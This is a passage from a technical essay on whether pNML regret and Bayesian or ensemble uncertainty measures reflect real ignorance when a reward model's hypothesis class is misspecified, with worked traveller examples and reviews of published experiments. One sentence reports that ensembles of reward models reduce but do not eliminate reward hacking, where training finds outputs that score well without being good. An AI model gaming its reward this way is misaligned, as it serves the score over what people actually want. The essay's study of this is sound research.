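Other ways of measuring uncertainty within a class behave similarly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with rules that label points as positive inside a rectangle and negative outside it. They keep every rectangle that agrees with the training data and treat a new point's label as certain if all of these rectangles agree on it. Two of their three new points get a certain label when the rectangles' sides must be parallel to the axes, but none does when the rectangles may also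 be tilted. The learner limited to parallel sides is more certain only because it started with stronger assumptions, so its certainty is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### A feature missing from the reward

A missing feature can produce a regret of exactly zero. The traveller in the earlier example cares about changes, but the class covers only price and duration. Suppose two journeys have the same price and duration, but one is direct and the other has two changes. Under every hypothesis, the two journeys have the same reward, so each is chosen with probability 1/2. pNML refits the model with each possible answer and gets 1/2 both times. K is therefore 1 and the reported regret is zero, even before any data arrive.

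If the traveller would take the direct train 95% of the time, the gap for this pair is 0.495 nats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2.9.

Asking the traveller about this pair does not help. Even if the traveller picks the direct train 95 times out of 100, every hypothesis gives those 100 answers the same probability, so the fitted weights do not change and K remains 1.

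Suppose the developer adds the number of changes as a third feature, but no past comparison involved journeys with different numbers of changes. The data therefore do not constrain the new weight. The model can fit either answer perfectly, so K is 2 and the reported regret is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. The learner has no new evidence about the traveller's attitude to changes, and it still predicts 1/2. The only difference is that the class now contains hypotheses in which changes matter.

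### What counts as lack of knowledge

Whether these examples show a fault in the regret depends partly on what epistemic uncertainty should include. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's own illustration of the term is the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who doesn't know whether it means "head" or "tail" may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can easily find out. They trace a learner's ignorance to two sources. One is the distance between the fitted hypothesis and the best one in the class, which shrinks as data accumulate. The other is the distance between the best hypothesis in the class and the best possible predictor. They count both as epistemic. (Their vocabulary is a trap for the unwary: they use "approximation uncertainty" for the distance that shrinks with data, and "model uncertainty" for what is here the approximation gap.)

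*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) turns this broad view into a measure. Its proposed estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the excess risk, a predictor's expected loss on a given input minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. For log-loss, the excess risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the forecast, D(P‖Q) in the identity above. By this measure, the learner with one probability for all days has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats, while pNML gives 0.0099.

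Many researchers use the term "epistemic uncertainty" more narrowly. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists and machine learning researchers, notes that in machine learning it usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. Regret fits this usage well, because more answers reduce it and it does not include the gap, which more answers cannot reduce.

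The dispute is about more than words, because the line between ignorance and randomness depends on what information is available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two groups that overlap when a learner measures only one feature but separate cleanly when it measures a second, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement.

The traveller's choices can be read in the same two ways. If the record contains no dates, and workdays and weekends come up at random, the choices look like tosses of a fair coin. The class contains that process, so by definition it is not misspecified, and the gap is zero. If the record contains dates, the same choices come from a process outside the class, and the gap is 0.368 nats. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states more generally that reducibility "depends heavily on what is defined as knowledge".

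By definition, regret measures ignorance relative to a stated class, and its defenders can say that any such measure must be relative to something. But the traveller dislikes changing trains whether or not the developer included a column for it. If the column is missing, a system that acts on the inferred reward will get the traveller's wishes wrong, so the broader notion is the one that matters for confidence in a reward. Fogel and Feder's remark that a learner with small regret is "reliable" holds only in the narrow sense, unless someone has separate grounds for thinking that the gap is small.

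### Bayesian posteriors and ensembles

The most common alternatives to NML have the same weakness. A Bayesian learner updates a prior distribution over the hypotheses to a posterior, whose spread measures uncertainty. For the class with one probability for all days and a uniform prior, the central 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 after 50 choices of A in 100, and from 0.49 to 0.51 after 10,000 choices with an even split. Neither interval contains 0.9 or 0.1, the traveller's actual probabilities. For the two journeys that differ only in changes, every pair of weights predicts 1/2, so the posterior for the forecast has no spread.

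*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that more data reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior but generally do not correct a wrong model. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) demonstrates this by fitting a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 observations from a sine wave. The posterior became more concentrated around the wrong model as the number of observations increased.

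In the abstract of *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) call widely used methods of this type "fundamentally incomplete". They argue that errors in the model make these methods overstate randomness and understate ignorance. The traveller's hundred choices show how large the effect can be. The forecast of 1/2 has a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would usually split this total by calculating how much the next choice would reveal about the hypothesis. That gives 0.005 nats for ignorance and 0.688 for randomness. For someone who can see the date, the correct figures are 0.368 and 0.325.

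*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies with a theorem about second-order models, which output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. If such a model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated, the spread of that distribution cannot encode the model's bias. The paper thus concedes much of the objection, but maintains that calibrated second-order models can still be trusted locally. The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of bias. Jiménez and colleagues measure bias against the true probability for each input, while the reply averages over cases that receive the same prediction. The forecast of 1/2 for every day has no bias on the averaged definition, because the traveller picks A half the time overall, but it is wrong by 0.4 on each particular day. Someone buying this traveller a ticket for a Tuesday needs the per-input definition.

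Bayesian intervals may cover too much or too little when the model is wrong, according to a 2012 result by Kleijn and van der Vaart that Lahlou and colleagues cite. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) gives an example of both. The task was to reconstruct underground seismic velocities using a model with the wrong sensor positions. The ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors, but in the central region it had more spread than an alternative posterior designed for prediction. A user therefore cannot correct for a wrong model class by widening every interval.

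An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much several trained models disagree. If a developer trained an ensemble on random resamples of the traveller's hundred choices, and each model used a single probability for all days, the forecasts would scatter around 1/2 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the models would nearly agree even though all of them were wrong. Lahlou and colleagues make the same criticism of deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained neural networks. They argue that disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal a systematic error that all of them share.

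Early evidence from language reward models points in this direction. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that ensembles of fine-tuned language models estimated uncertainty poorly, and suggested that separately pre-trained models might do better. This fits the idea that models with a common origin share errors. It doesn't show that a wrong hypothesis class caused the poor estimates, because copies of one pre-trained model may agree too much even when the class is adequate. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which training finds outputs that score well without being good.

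### Can a method report on hypotheses it was never given?

The natural defence of NML is that no method can account for hypotheses it was never given, so it is unfair to fault the regret for the developer's choice of hypothesis class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman come close to this position, although they count uncertainty about whether the class is right as ignorance. They write that quantifying this ignorance would require a learner to represent uncertainty over many candidate classes, and they doubt that this is feasible in practice. They also consider the assumption that the class is valid partly unavoidable, because a learner can conclude very little without assumptions.

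The defence is correct about log K, but it is too strong as a claim about all methods, because some can respond to a misfit without a list of alternative hypotheses.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) keeps the same class but weights the hypotheses so that their averaged forecast fits the data well. Suppose the measurements have a standard deviation of 2, but every hypothesis is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and only the mean varies. An ordinary posterior concentrates on one mean, so its forecasts are too narrow. A predictively oriented posterior can spread its weight over a range of means, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, which gives the averaged forecast the right width. This spread doesn't vanish as data accumulate, so it carries some information about the misfit.

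This approach works only if some average of hypotheses fits better than any single one, and no average does for the traveller. An equal mixture of a 0.9 hypothesis and a 0.1 hypothesis predicts 1/2 for every choice, as the fair coin does. For the two journeys that differ only in changes, every hypothesis predicts 1/2, so every average of them does too.

Lahlou and colleagues instead propose direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. They record the main model's loss on each case in a held-out dataset and train a second model to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate of the loss due to randomness from this prediction gives an estimate of the excess risk. The second model doesn't require a theory of the true process, but its training data must include cases where the main model fails.

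The method works best when the main model is confident and wrong. For the person with circular preferences, pNML gives A a probability of 0.87 against C. If that forecast were right, its expected log-loss would be about 0.39 nats. The actual figure is about 1.5 nats, so a modest number of direct comparisons between A and C would show that the forecast is wrong.

A mistaken forecast of 1/2 is harder to detect. Its log-loss is 0.693 nats whatever the person chooses, so the second model learns only this constant. Detecting the mistake then depends entirely on the estimate of randomness. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that when no such estimate is available, a user can set the randomness to zero and treat the predicted loss as a cautious upper limit. But this gives 0.693 nats both for a traveller who is indifferent and for one who strongly prefers the direct train.

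Asking the same question repeatedly can separate randomness in the answers from error in the forecast. Lahlou and colleagues describe this remedy for squared loss, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where one answer counts as 1 and the other as 0. A forecast of 1/2 always has a squared loss of 0.25. If the traveller picks the direct train 95% of the time, the variance of repeated answers accounts for about 0.05 of that loss. The remaining 0.20 is the square of 0.45, the difference between the forecast and the true probability. Ten or twenty answers would be enough to show that something is wrong, without anyone having to guess that the traveller cares about changing trains.

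The day of the week is a harder case. If the repeated questions fall on both workdays and weekends, the answers split evenly, their variance is 0.25, and the estimated excess is zero. To detect the effect, someone has to think of keeping the kind of day fixed. If the record includes dates, it already contains the evidence, and comparing code lengths with a richer class is another way to use it. If the dates are missing, the defence holds, and no calculation on that record can recover the missing context.

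A forecast of 1/2 is cautious about the choice, as a defender might also point out, because it commits to neither journey. But in a Bradley-Terry model it also means a reward difference of zero. With K equal to 2, the result would indicate uncertainty about which journey the traveller prefers, but with K equal to 1 it indicates complete certainty that the traveller likes both equally. A booking system that relied on that second result would not pay extra for the direct train.

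The false certainty also affects which questions the learner asks. To save effort, many systems ask people to judge only the comparisons with the most uncertainty. If log K is the measure, the comparison between the two journeys that differ only in changes ranks last and stays there. Lahlou and colleagues show a similar failure in a simulation with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting curves. With data from both ends of an interval, the process badly underestimated its error in the middle. After five more observations, its estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere, so the learner had no reason to explore the region where the process had been wrong.

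## The case that flexible model classes remove most of the problem

The hypothesis classes in these examples were very small, with one probability for all days or two weights for price and duration. Neural networks are far more flexible. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an image classifier can fit its training images perfectly even when their labels are random. If a class can fit almost any labelling, it contains almost everything that might be true. The approximation gap would then be close to zero, and regret would account for almost all of a learner's avoidable error. This argument is implicit in the work that applies pNML to neural networks, where log K is used as a confidence score and the gap gets little attention.

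A more flexible model class would help with the person whose preferences are circular, for whom the Bradley-Terry model gave a bad prediction and a regret close to zero. A class with an independent probability for each pair can perfectly fit either answer about A and C, the pair missing from the record. K is then 2 and the regret is 0.693 nats, which correctly indicates high uncertainty.

### How distance from the data raises K

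When a new case resembles many training cases, a model refitted with the wrong label still has to fit those training cases, so it gives that label a low probability. When the new case is far from all of them, refitting can give any label a high probability. K, the sum of these probabilities across labels, then approaches the number of labels, such as 10 for a classifier with ten categories.

Linear regression shows the effect in its purest form. The pNML forecast in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* implies that

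K = 1 + xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where *x* is the new input and the rows of X are the training inputs. With one feature, no constant term and a hundred training inputs of size 1, K is 1.01 for a new input of size 1, 2 for an input of size 10, and 101 for an input of size 100. (It can exceed 2 because the outcome is a number and not a two-way choice.) The recorded outcomes do not appear in the formula. K would be the same if they followed a curve that no straight line fits, so it measures distance from the data and not how well the model fits them.

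### Refitting an image classifier

The main experiments with neural networks date from 2019 to 2021. They used image classifiers that are small by current standards, and none involved a language model.

Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each test image and each category, they added the image to the training data with that label and trained the network's last layers for ten more passes through the data. They used base-10 logarithms, so the regret runs from 0 to 1. pNML was no more accurate than the ordinary network, at about 92%, but its average log-loss was 0.167, compared with the ordinary network's 0.194, mostly because it avoided very large losses. About 70% of the images had a regret below 0.23, and pNML classified 99% of those correctly. Regret also separated the photographs from random noise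 and from pictures of house numbers much better than scores computed from the network's ordinary probabilities.

If a network can fit any label on the test image, K should be 10 for every image and the score should be useless. Bibas and colleagues argued that this does not happen when the data are learnable, and the average regret in this experiment was only 0.14, which corresponds to a K of about 1.4. But K stayed low because each refit started from the trained network, changed only the last layers, took small steps and soon stopped. Without those limits, a network that can memorize thousands of random labels could presumably memorize one more. The effective hypothesis class was the set of networks that this procedure could reach, which is much smaller than the set that the architecture can represent.

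In a second experiment, they replaced some of the training labels with random ones and trained a network until it fitted all of them.

| Chance that a training label was random | Accuracy of pNML | Log-loss of the ordinary network | Log-loss of pNML | Average regret (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 47% | 2.63 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
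| 80% | 17% | 5.49 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 9% | 6.29 | 1.28 | 0.89 |

High regret is a clear sign that something is wrong with the labels, but a poor measure of how wrong they are. Between 20% and 100% random labels, accuracy fell from 74% to 9% while regret rose only from 0.81 to 0.89. With mostly random labels, pNML did much better than the ordinary network but worse than an even guess among the ten categories, which has a log-loss of 1. Even with clean labels, regret was 0.49, more than three times its value in the first experiment on the same photographs. The second experiment used a different network, no regularization and larger steps in the refits.

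For a coin, random outcomes do not raise the regret. They probably raise it here because a network that has memorized noise has a category boundary close to almost every image, so a brief refit can change how it classifies an image. Human choices are also noisy, so a flexible reward model that fits every recorded choice might produce high regret even for kinds of comparison that people have judged many times.

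The most revealing test used images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Under the strongest alteration, pNML's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%, but its average regret rose only from 0.15 to 0.33. The genie's loss made up 1.39 of pNML's log-loss of 1.72 on these images. Even networks refitted with the correct label classified only 53% of the images correctly. If the model class could have fitted any label, the genie would have had almost no loss. The refits were limited enough to make K informative, but this also meant that most of the loss was the genie's, which regret does not include.

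### A posterior in place of the refits

Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, made the refits much cheaper by replacing the training data with a summary.

1. After ordinary training, fit a normal distribution *q* over the network's weights as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.
2. For a new input and each possible label, adjust the weights to maximize the log-probability of the label plus the log-density of the weights under *q*.
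3. Divide the resulting label probabilities by their sum.

The log of the exact posterior is the log-likelihood of the training data plus the log of the prior, up to a constant. Using the exact posterior in the second step would therefore be the same as refitting on the full dataset with a penalty on the weights. Replacing it with a normal distribution gives a quadratic approximation to that objective. Zhou and Levine showed that the error in the refitted weights shrinks like 1/n² for smooth, convex losses, but neural networks do not meet those conditions. On one network, their method took 0.37 seconds per image, versus 102 seconds for a single pass of direct refitting.

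They tested the method on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as blurring, at increasing severity. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions with similar confidence. On the most severe rotations and corruptions, the method had a much lower calibration error than Bayesian averaging over the same *q*, with about the same accuracy.

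On unaltered photographs, the method's calibration error was lower than that of Bayesian averaging with one type of posterior (1.2 versus 2.8 percentage points), but higher with another type (3.6 versus 1.0) and on a larger network (1.2 versus 0.4). On unaltered digits, the method was underconfident. A method that lowered its confidence everywhere would also be well calibrated where accuracy collapses and poorly calibrated where accuracy stays high, so better calibration under severe shift does not show that K identifies the unfamiliar cases.

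The reported K was also not the exact NML normalizer. For almost all unaltered digits, it was higher than the K from direct refitting, because *q* constrained the weights less than the training data did. Zhou and Levine found that this extra conservatism improved calibration on strongly rotated digits, so part of the success came from departing from NML. With one type of posterior, they also needed a factor to set how tightly *q* constrained the weights, which they tuned on validation data to 0.5 for one network and 1.5 for another. Direct refitting also requires such choices. The probability of the proposed label fluctuated during the refit, and using its highest value in the last pass instead of its final value made the predictions more conservative.

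Such shortcuts also undermine the guarantee that average log K limits pNML's excess loss over the best network in the class. The proof requires the genie's hypothesis to depend only on which cases are in the pool, but a short extra round of training on the new case makes the hypothesis depend on which case is new. The proof also requires the genie to minimize total loss over the pool, which a few training steps in the last layers do not achieve. pNML's loss still equals the refitted model's loss plus log K, but the proof no longer shows that the refitted model does as well as the best network.

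### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with one layer

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoided refits altogether. They froze the network up to its last layer, treated the inputs to that layer as fixed features, and worked out how one additional case would change the layer. Their formula for the regret is

log Σᵢ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢᵃ(1 − pᵢ)).

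Here pᵢ is the network's ordinary probability for label *i*. The exponent *a* runs from 0, when the training data cover the new case's features very well, to 1, when the new case has a component in a direction absent from the training data.

The standard score for a detector is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of the photographs with a hundred categories, using regret instead of the network's highest probability raised the score from 82.6% to 96.2% on house numbers and from 30.6% to 100% on noise images. Improvements over the best existing detectors were smaller, for example from 97.0% to 97.5% on house numbers, but regret helped in nearly all of the 74 tests.

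This formula does not give the exact NML regret either. For two equally likely labels and *a* = 1, its K is 4/3, whereas exact pNML for logistic regression gives 2. The formula replaces the maximum-likelihood refit with a single least-squares update, which moves the probability of each label from 1/2 to 2/3 rather than to 1.

The score can be low even far from the training data. Bibas and colleagues note that the regret is zero for any input far enough from the boundary between categories, however poorly the training data cover it. Exact pNML for logistic regression behaves similarly. Suppose a traveller has made 100 choices between journeys that differ only in price, always by 10 euros, and chose the cheaper one 73 times. For another pair with a 10-euro difference, the regret is 0.0099 nats. It rises to 0.022 nats for a difference of 20 euros but falls to 0.005 for 100 euros. At 100 euros,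 the fitted probability of choosing the cheaper journey is 0.99995, and one contrary answer would lower it only to 0.995. A real traveller might suspect that something is wrong with such a cheap ticket, but the recorded choices provide no evidence about that.

Bibas and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images tended to produce shorter feature vectors, and in their formula a shorter vector in the same direction has a lower regret. They rescaled all feature vectors to the same length before computing the score. The correction is sensible but comes from looking at the data rather than from NML theory.

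These detection results support log K as a measure of how unusual an input is in terms of the features a network has learned. They give little support to the argument about flexible classes, because a single layer on frozen features is not a flexible class. A reward model with frozen features can still leave out something people care about, as the traveller's reward left out the number of changes.

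### A reward built from examples of success

MURAL, the robot-learning method of Li and colleagues, uses a classifier's pNML probability of success as the reward. The user provides 150 examples of success, and the examples of failure are states the robot visits under its current policy (its rule for choosing actions). As the robot trains on the reward, the states it visits become new examples of failure.

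If every state has its own parameter, the reward has a simple form. For a state that appears G times among the success examples and N times among the visited states, the coin formula gives a reward of

(G+1)/(N+G+2).

When G is zero, the reward is 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after 8 visits and 1/100 after 98. Exploration methods often use a bonus of this kind, which shrinks as the robot visits a state more often.

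In practice the states are continuous and the classifier is a neural network. Direct refitting took 15 to 21 seconds per state, so one round of training would have taken four to six hours. Li and colleagues instead used meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each practice task consisted of the existing data plus one state with a proposed label of success or failure. One training step from the learned starting weights then approximated a full refit. This reduced the time to score a state to about 0.009 seconds and the time for a round of training to 39 to 74 seconds.

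The seven test tasks, all simulated, were navigating two mazes, pushing a puck, opening a door, lifting a ball, walking through a maze on four legs, and repositioning an object with a jointed hand. MURAL did better on all seven than earlier methods, including one that used an ordinary classifier in the same cycle. A fixed reward for getting closer to the goal did about as well on some tasks.

The advantage depended on generalization as well as on visit counts. Performance was poor when the pNML classifier was given no success examples and served only as a novelty bonus. Li and colleagues also divided a maze into a 16-by-16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that similar coordinates no longer meant nearby places. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while the ordinary classifier failed, but MURAL did better with the original coordinates. For the jointed hand, they gave the classifier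 only the object's position, which assumes that nothing else matters for success.

These experiments measured whether robots completed tasks, not whether log K reliably measured confidence in the reward. The failure labels also record where the robot has been rather than what the user dislikes. Suppose the user forgot to include one kind of success. With a separate parameter for each state, after 98 visits to such a state its reward would be 1/100 and the regret only 0.01 nats, even though nobody had ever judged that state.

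Li and colleagues tested a related case, a maze with five success examples on the left and five unlisted goals on the right. MURAL found the unlisted goals, but it did so because it kept exploring and the simulation gave a reward when it reached them. A user who forgot about a goal would not have programmed a reward for reaching it.

### The price of flexibility

A class with a free parameter for every pair of options contains every process with a fixed choice probability for each pair and independent choices. But data on one pair don't affect its predictions for another, so its regret is one bit for every pair missing from the record, even if the record contains thousands of similar pairs. A catalogue of 1,000 journeys has 499,500 pairs, and long answers from a language model hardly ever repeat word for word, so almost every new comparison would have a regret of one bit. The guarantee for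 exchangeable data then ensures only that pNML's average log-loss is at most one bit above the best member's, and predicting 50/50 for every comparison would also meet that bound.

A small class can have the same problem. Suppose a buyer would reject every flat except perhaps one, and the class has one hypothesis for each flat that might be acceptable and one for rejecting them all. After 1,000 rejections, the class can perfectly fit either a "yes" or a "no" to the next flat, so K is 2 and pNML gives a 50% probability of acceptance. But if 1,001 flats come in random order, the chance that the acceptable flat comes last is at most 1 in 1,001.

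Learning theorists would call this class simple. Its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way, is 1, because no hypothesis says "yes" to two flats. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, report that pNML and related learners may fail on simple classes that other methods can learn. They propose a different criterion, which leaves out each of N cases in turn, predicts it from the rest, and averages the regret. They prove that for any class of VC dimension *d*, some learner can keep this average to about

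d · log(N)/N.

For 1,001 flats, that is about 0.007 nats, compared with 0.693 for pNML. A high K therefore does not always mean that the data leave the answer uncertain.

But this result does not support the argument for flexible classes, because a network that can fit every possible labelling of N cases has a VC dimension of at least N, which makes the bound at least log N, far worse than a coin flip. Networks generalize anyway, presumably because training favours some of the functions they can represent over others. This bias acts as an assumption about the world, which may be wrong for a particular person. A penalty on large weights is an explicit assumption of the same kind, so when it lowers K for an unfamiliar case, the added confidence comes from the penalty, not the data.

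### A flexible reward with a fixed choice model

In reward learning, each hypothesis consists of a reward function and a choice model, and using a neural network usually makes only the reward function flexible. The network may be able to give any reward to any text, but the standard approach still combines it with the Bradley-Terry choice model.

In the example of circular preferences, the model class already gave A, B and C separate, unrestricted rewards, so its reward function was as flexible as possible. The regret for A against C was still close to zero because the error was in the choice model. Similarly, if a traveller tends to click on the first journey listed, a larger reward network does not help unless the network's inputs include the order of the list.

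A network could instead take both options as input and predict the choice directly. It could represent circular preferences and, if it knew the order of the list, the traveller's habit too. But it would output a choice probability for each pair rather than a reward for each option. A developer would still have to decide what an agent should pursue for a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

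## Whether learning in a wrong class still finds its best member

In most of the examples so far, such as those with coins and small sets of weights, a learner with enough data came close to the best member of its hypothesis class, so using a wrong class added little error beyond the approximation gap. In some larger classes, a learner can settle on hypotheses much worse than the best one, and more data does not always help.

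This failure matters more for rewards than for forecasts. pNML can take each answer's probability from a different refitted model, but an agent usually pursues a single reward function selected from the class.

### One good rule among endless bad ones

The clearest case is a theorem about classification. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, studied a two-part code, which describes a set of labels by naming a rule and then listing the cases where the rule is wrong. Naming the k-th rule takes roughly log₂ k bits. If the rule has an error rate of *e* on *m* cases, the list takes about m·H(e) bits, where

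H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e).

MDL selects the rule with the shortest total description. This amounts to assuming that each rule errs at the same rate on every kind of case.

Their construction violates that assumption. Restated for choices between two options, with numbers filled in, it works as follows.

1. A fair coin decides whether the person picks A or B.
2. One good rule names the wrong option with probability 0.2 in every comparison.
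3. In 60% of comparisons, the hard ones, each of infinitely many bad rules is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
4. In the remaining 40%, the easy ones, every bad rule is right.

Each bad rule therefore errs in 30% of comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons, the good rule has made about 200 errors, and listing them takes about 720 bits. A given bad rule has about one chance in 2⁶⁰⁰ of getting all the hard comparisons right. There are infinitely many bad rules, so at least one of the first few times 2⁶⁰⁰ rules has probably made no errors. Identifying that rule takes little more than 600 bits, and there are no errors to list.

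MDL therefore selects a bad rule. Because the rule fits every comparison so far, its error rate appears to be near zero, but it will be wrong in 30% of new comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the description takes about 7,200 bits using the best rule and 6,000 using a bad one, a larger gap than before. MDL usually selects a different bad rule this time, because the earlier one makes errors on the added comparisons.

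Grünwald and Langford prove that the probability of this failure approaches one as data accumulate. The construction works whenever the bad rules' error rate is below half of H(μ), where μ is the good rule's error rate. The gap between the two rates can be largest when μ is 0.2, where it can approach 0.16. They prove the same failure for a Bayesian who picks the most probable rule and for one who lets all the rules vote in proportion to their posterior probability. The Bayesian vote's long-run average error rate, however, cannot exceed H(μ).

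The result depends on how many bits the code uses to name later rules. If naming the k-th rule takes 2 log₂ k bits, bad rules can beat the good one only if their error rate is below a quarter of H(μ). The failure in the example above then cannot occur, but it returns when the good rule is accurate enough. Giving the good rule a high prior probability does not prevent the failure, because it saves only a fixed number of bits. If the class contained the true process, by contrast, any positive prior probability would be enough for a Bayesian to find it eventually.

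The data themselves are not to blame. Grünwald and Langford show that another method succeeds on every problem of this type. It selects the rule that minimizes

training error rate + √[(ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m],

where P is the rule's prior probability. After 1,000 comparisons, this comes to about 0.26 for the good rule (with a prior probability of 1/2) and 0.46 for the bad rule with the perfect record. The method compares bounds on error rates, which is what the user cares about here, and not lengths of descriptions.

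### Regression with points that are too easy

A class of infinitely many independent rules is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. They simulated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four features, plus normal noise with a variance of 1/20. For each case, they tossed a coin to decide whether to replace all the features and the outcome with zeros. About half the points therefore lay exactly on the true line, which made them easy.

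The learner averaged over models that used the first feature, the first two, and so on up to the first 50 or 100. The class contained the correct line, but every hypothesis wrongly assumed that the noise variance was the same at every point. The best member used the four relevant features and a variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20.

With up to 50 features, the Bayesian forecast's expected squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the best member's until there were roughly 100 cases. The posterior favoured models with far too many features and overstated its accuracy. It recovered with more data, but needed much more when the class allowed 100 features instead of 50. In a comparison experiment with constant noise, Bayesian learning worked very well, and allowing 50 more features made almost no difference.

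In a version with polynomial curves, removing the easy points fixed the problem, even though the fitted curve should have passed exactly through them. Standard selection criteria and cross-validation also did badly in the main experiment.

Grünwald and van Ommen note that these simulations do not prove the learner would fail forever with unlimited features. They also concede that an analyst would probably notice so many identical points. When they added a little variation to the easy points, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale.

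### How bad hypotheses compress well together

Both failures happen because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any hypothesis in it. If data come from a distribution *q*, a forecaster *p* rarely beats *q* by much. The average of p/q under *q* is at most 1, because *p*'s probabilities add up to at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that *p*'s total log-loss is at least *k* nats below *q*'s is at most e⁻ᵏ. Grünwald and van Ommen use a version of this result called the no-hypercompression inequality, which can also serve as a test of the model.

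The inequality applies to the true distribution, but not to the best member of a wrong class. In the regression experiment, the Bayesian forecast was more than 30 nats ahead of the best member after about 90 cases. Under the model and prior, a lead this large had a probability below e⁻³⁰. The forecast got ahead by having very little variance at the easy points, which a single hypothesis could do only by having the same small variance everywhere. The forecast's predicted averages were wrong at other points, but it lost less there than it gained at the easy points.

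The bad classification rules can do the same. Those with perfect records agree on every easy comparison and split about evenly on the hard ones. If a learner averages over many of them, its forecast has almost no log-loss on the easy 40% of comparisons and a loss of one bit on the hard 60%, or 0.6 bits on average. That is better than the good rule's average of 0.72 bits, even though a learner who follows any one of the bad rules is wrong 30% of the time.

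A class with only two coins shows where the mathematics breaks down. Let their chances of heads be 0.2 and 0.8, and let the true coin's chance be 0.6. The 0.8 coin is the best member. Compared with it, the 0.2 coin gives heads a quarter of the probability and tails four times the probability. The average ratio is

0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75.

This is above 1, so the argument for the inequality no longer works. The learner still finds the better coin eventually, but slowly. After 50 tosses, there is about a 10% chance that the data do not yet favour it. If the true chance of heads were 0.8, that probability would be about two in a million.

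This cannot happen in a convex class, which contains every average of its members. Let *f\** be the best member and *f* any other member. A mixture of the two that gives *f* a small weight ε is also in the class, so its expected log-loss cannot be below that of *f\**. As ε increases from zero, the loss initially changes at a rate of 1 − E[f/f\*], so this rate cannot be negative. The average ratio is then at most 1, and the inequality holds for the best member just as it does for a true distribution. For example, if the class contains every coin between 0.2 and 0.8, the best member is the 0.6 coin and the average ratio is exactly 1 for every other coin.

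The Bradley-Terry class is not convex, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Adding all the averages would make it convex, but the average of several reward functions' forecasts may not match those of any single reward function. Grünwald and Langford add that the distribution closest to the truth in such an enlarged class may make more classification errors than the best rule in the original class.

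Comparing NML code lengths does not avoid the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen note that NML and Bayesian codes have almost the same lengths, so NML codes can also compress better than any code based on a single member. When that happens, a short NML code is not evidence that the class contains a good hypothesis. They suggest designing codes that cannot compress better on average than the best member.

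### Giving each observation less weight

The proposed repair raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. A power below 1 weakens the evidence from each case, so a lucky streak has less influence.

A theorem by Grünwald and Mehta gives a condition for a safe power. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, restate it. The theorem requires a positive number η̄ such that

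E[(f/f\*)^η̄] ≤ 1

for every member *f*. For the two coins, a calculation gives a largest possible η̄ of 0.29. It would be 1 if the true chance of heads were 0.8, when the class is correct.

If the condition holds and η is below η̄, the theorem bounds the expected squared distance between *f\** and a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. The bound is

η/(η̄ − η) × expected complexity,

where the complexity is the posterior's average excess loss over *f\** on the training data, plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior divided by ηn. At η = 1, the complexity equals the Bayesian mixture's regret per case against the best member. Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and Mehta also generalized the NML formula, and with it Shtarkov's sum, so that Bayesian, two-part and NML codes are all special cases.

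Low regret therefore does not show that learning has found the best member. In the regression experiment, regret was low, even negative, because a mixture of poor hypotheses predicted well. The theorem rules this out only if the power is small enough, and the largest safe power depends on the unknown true process.

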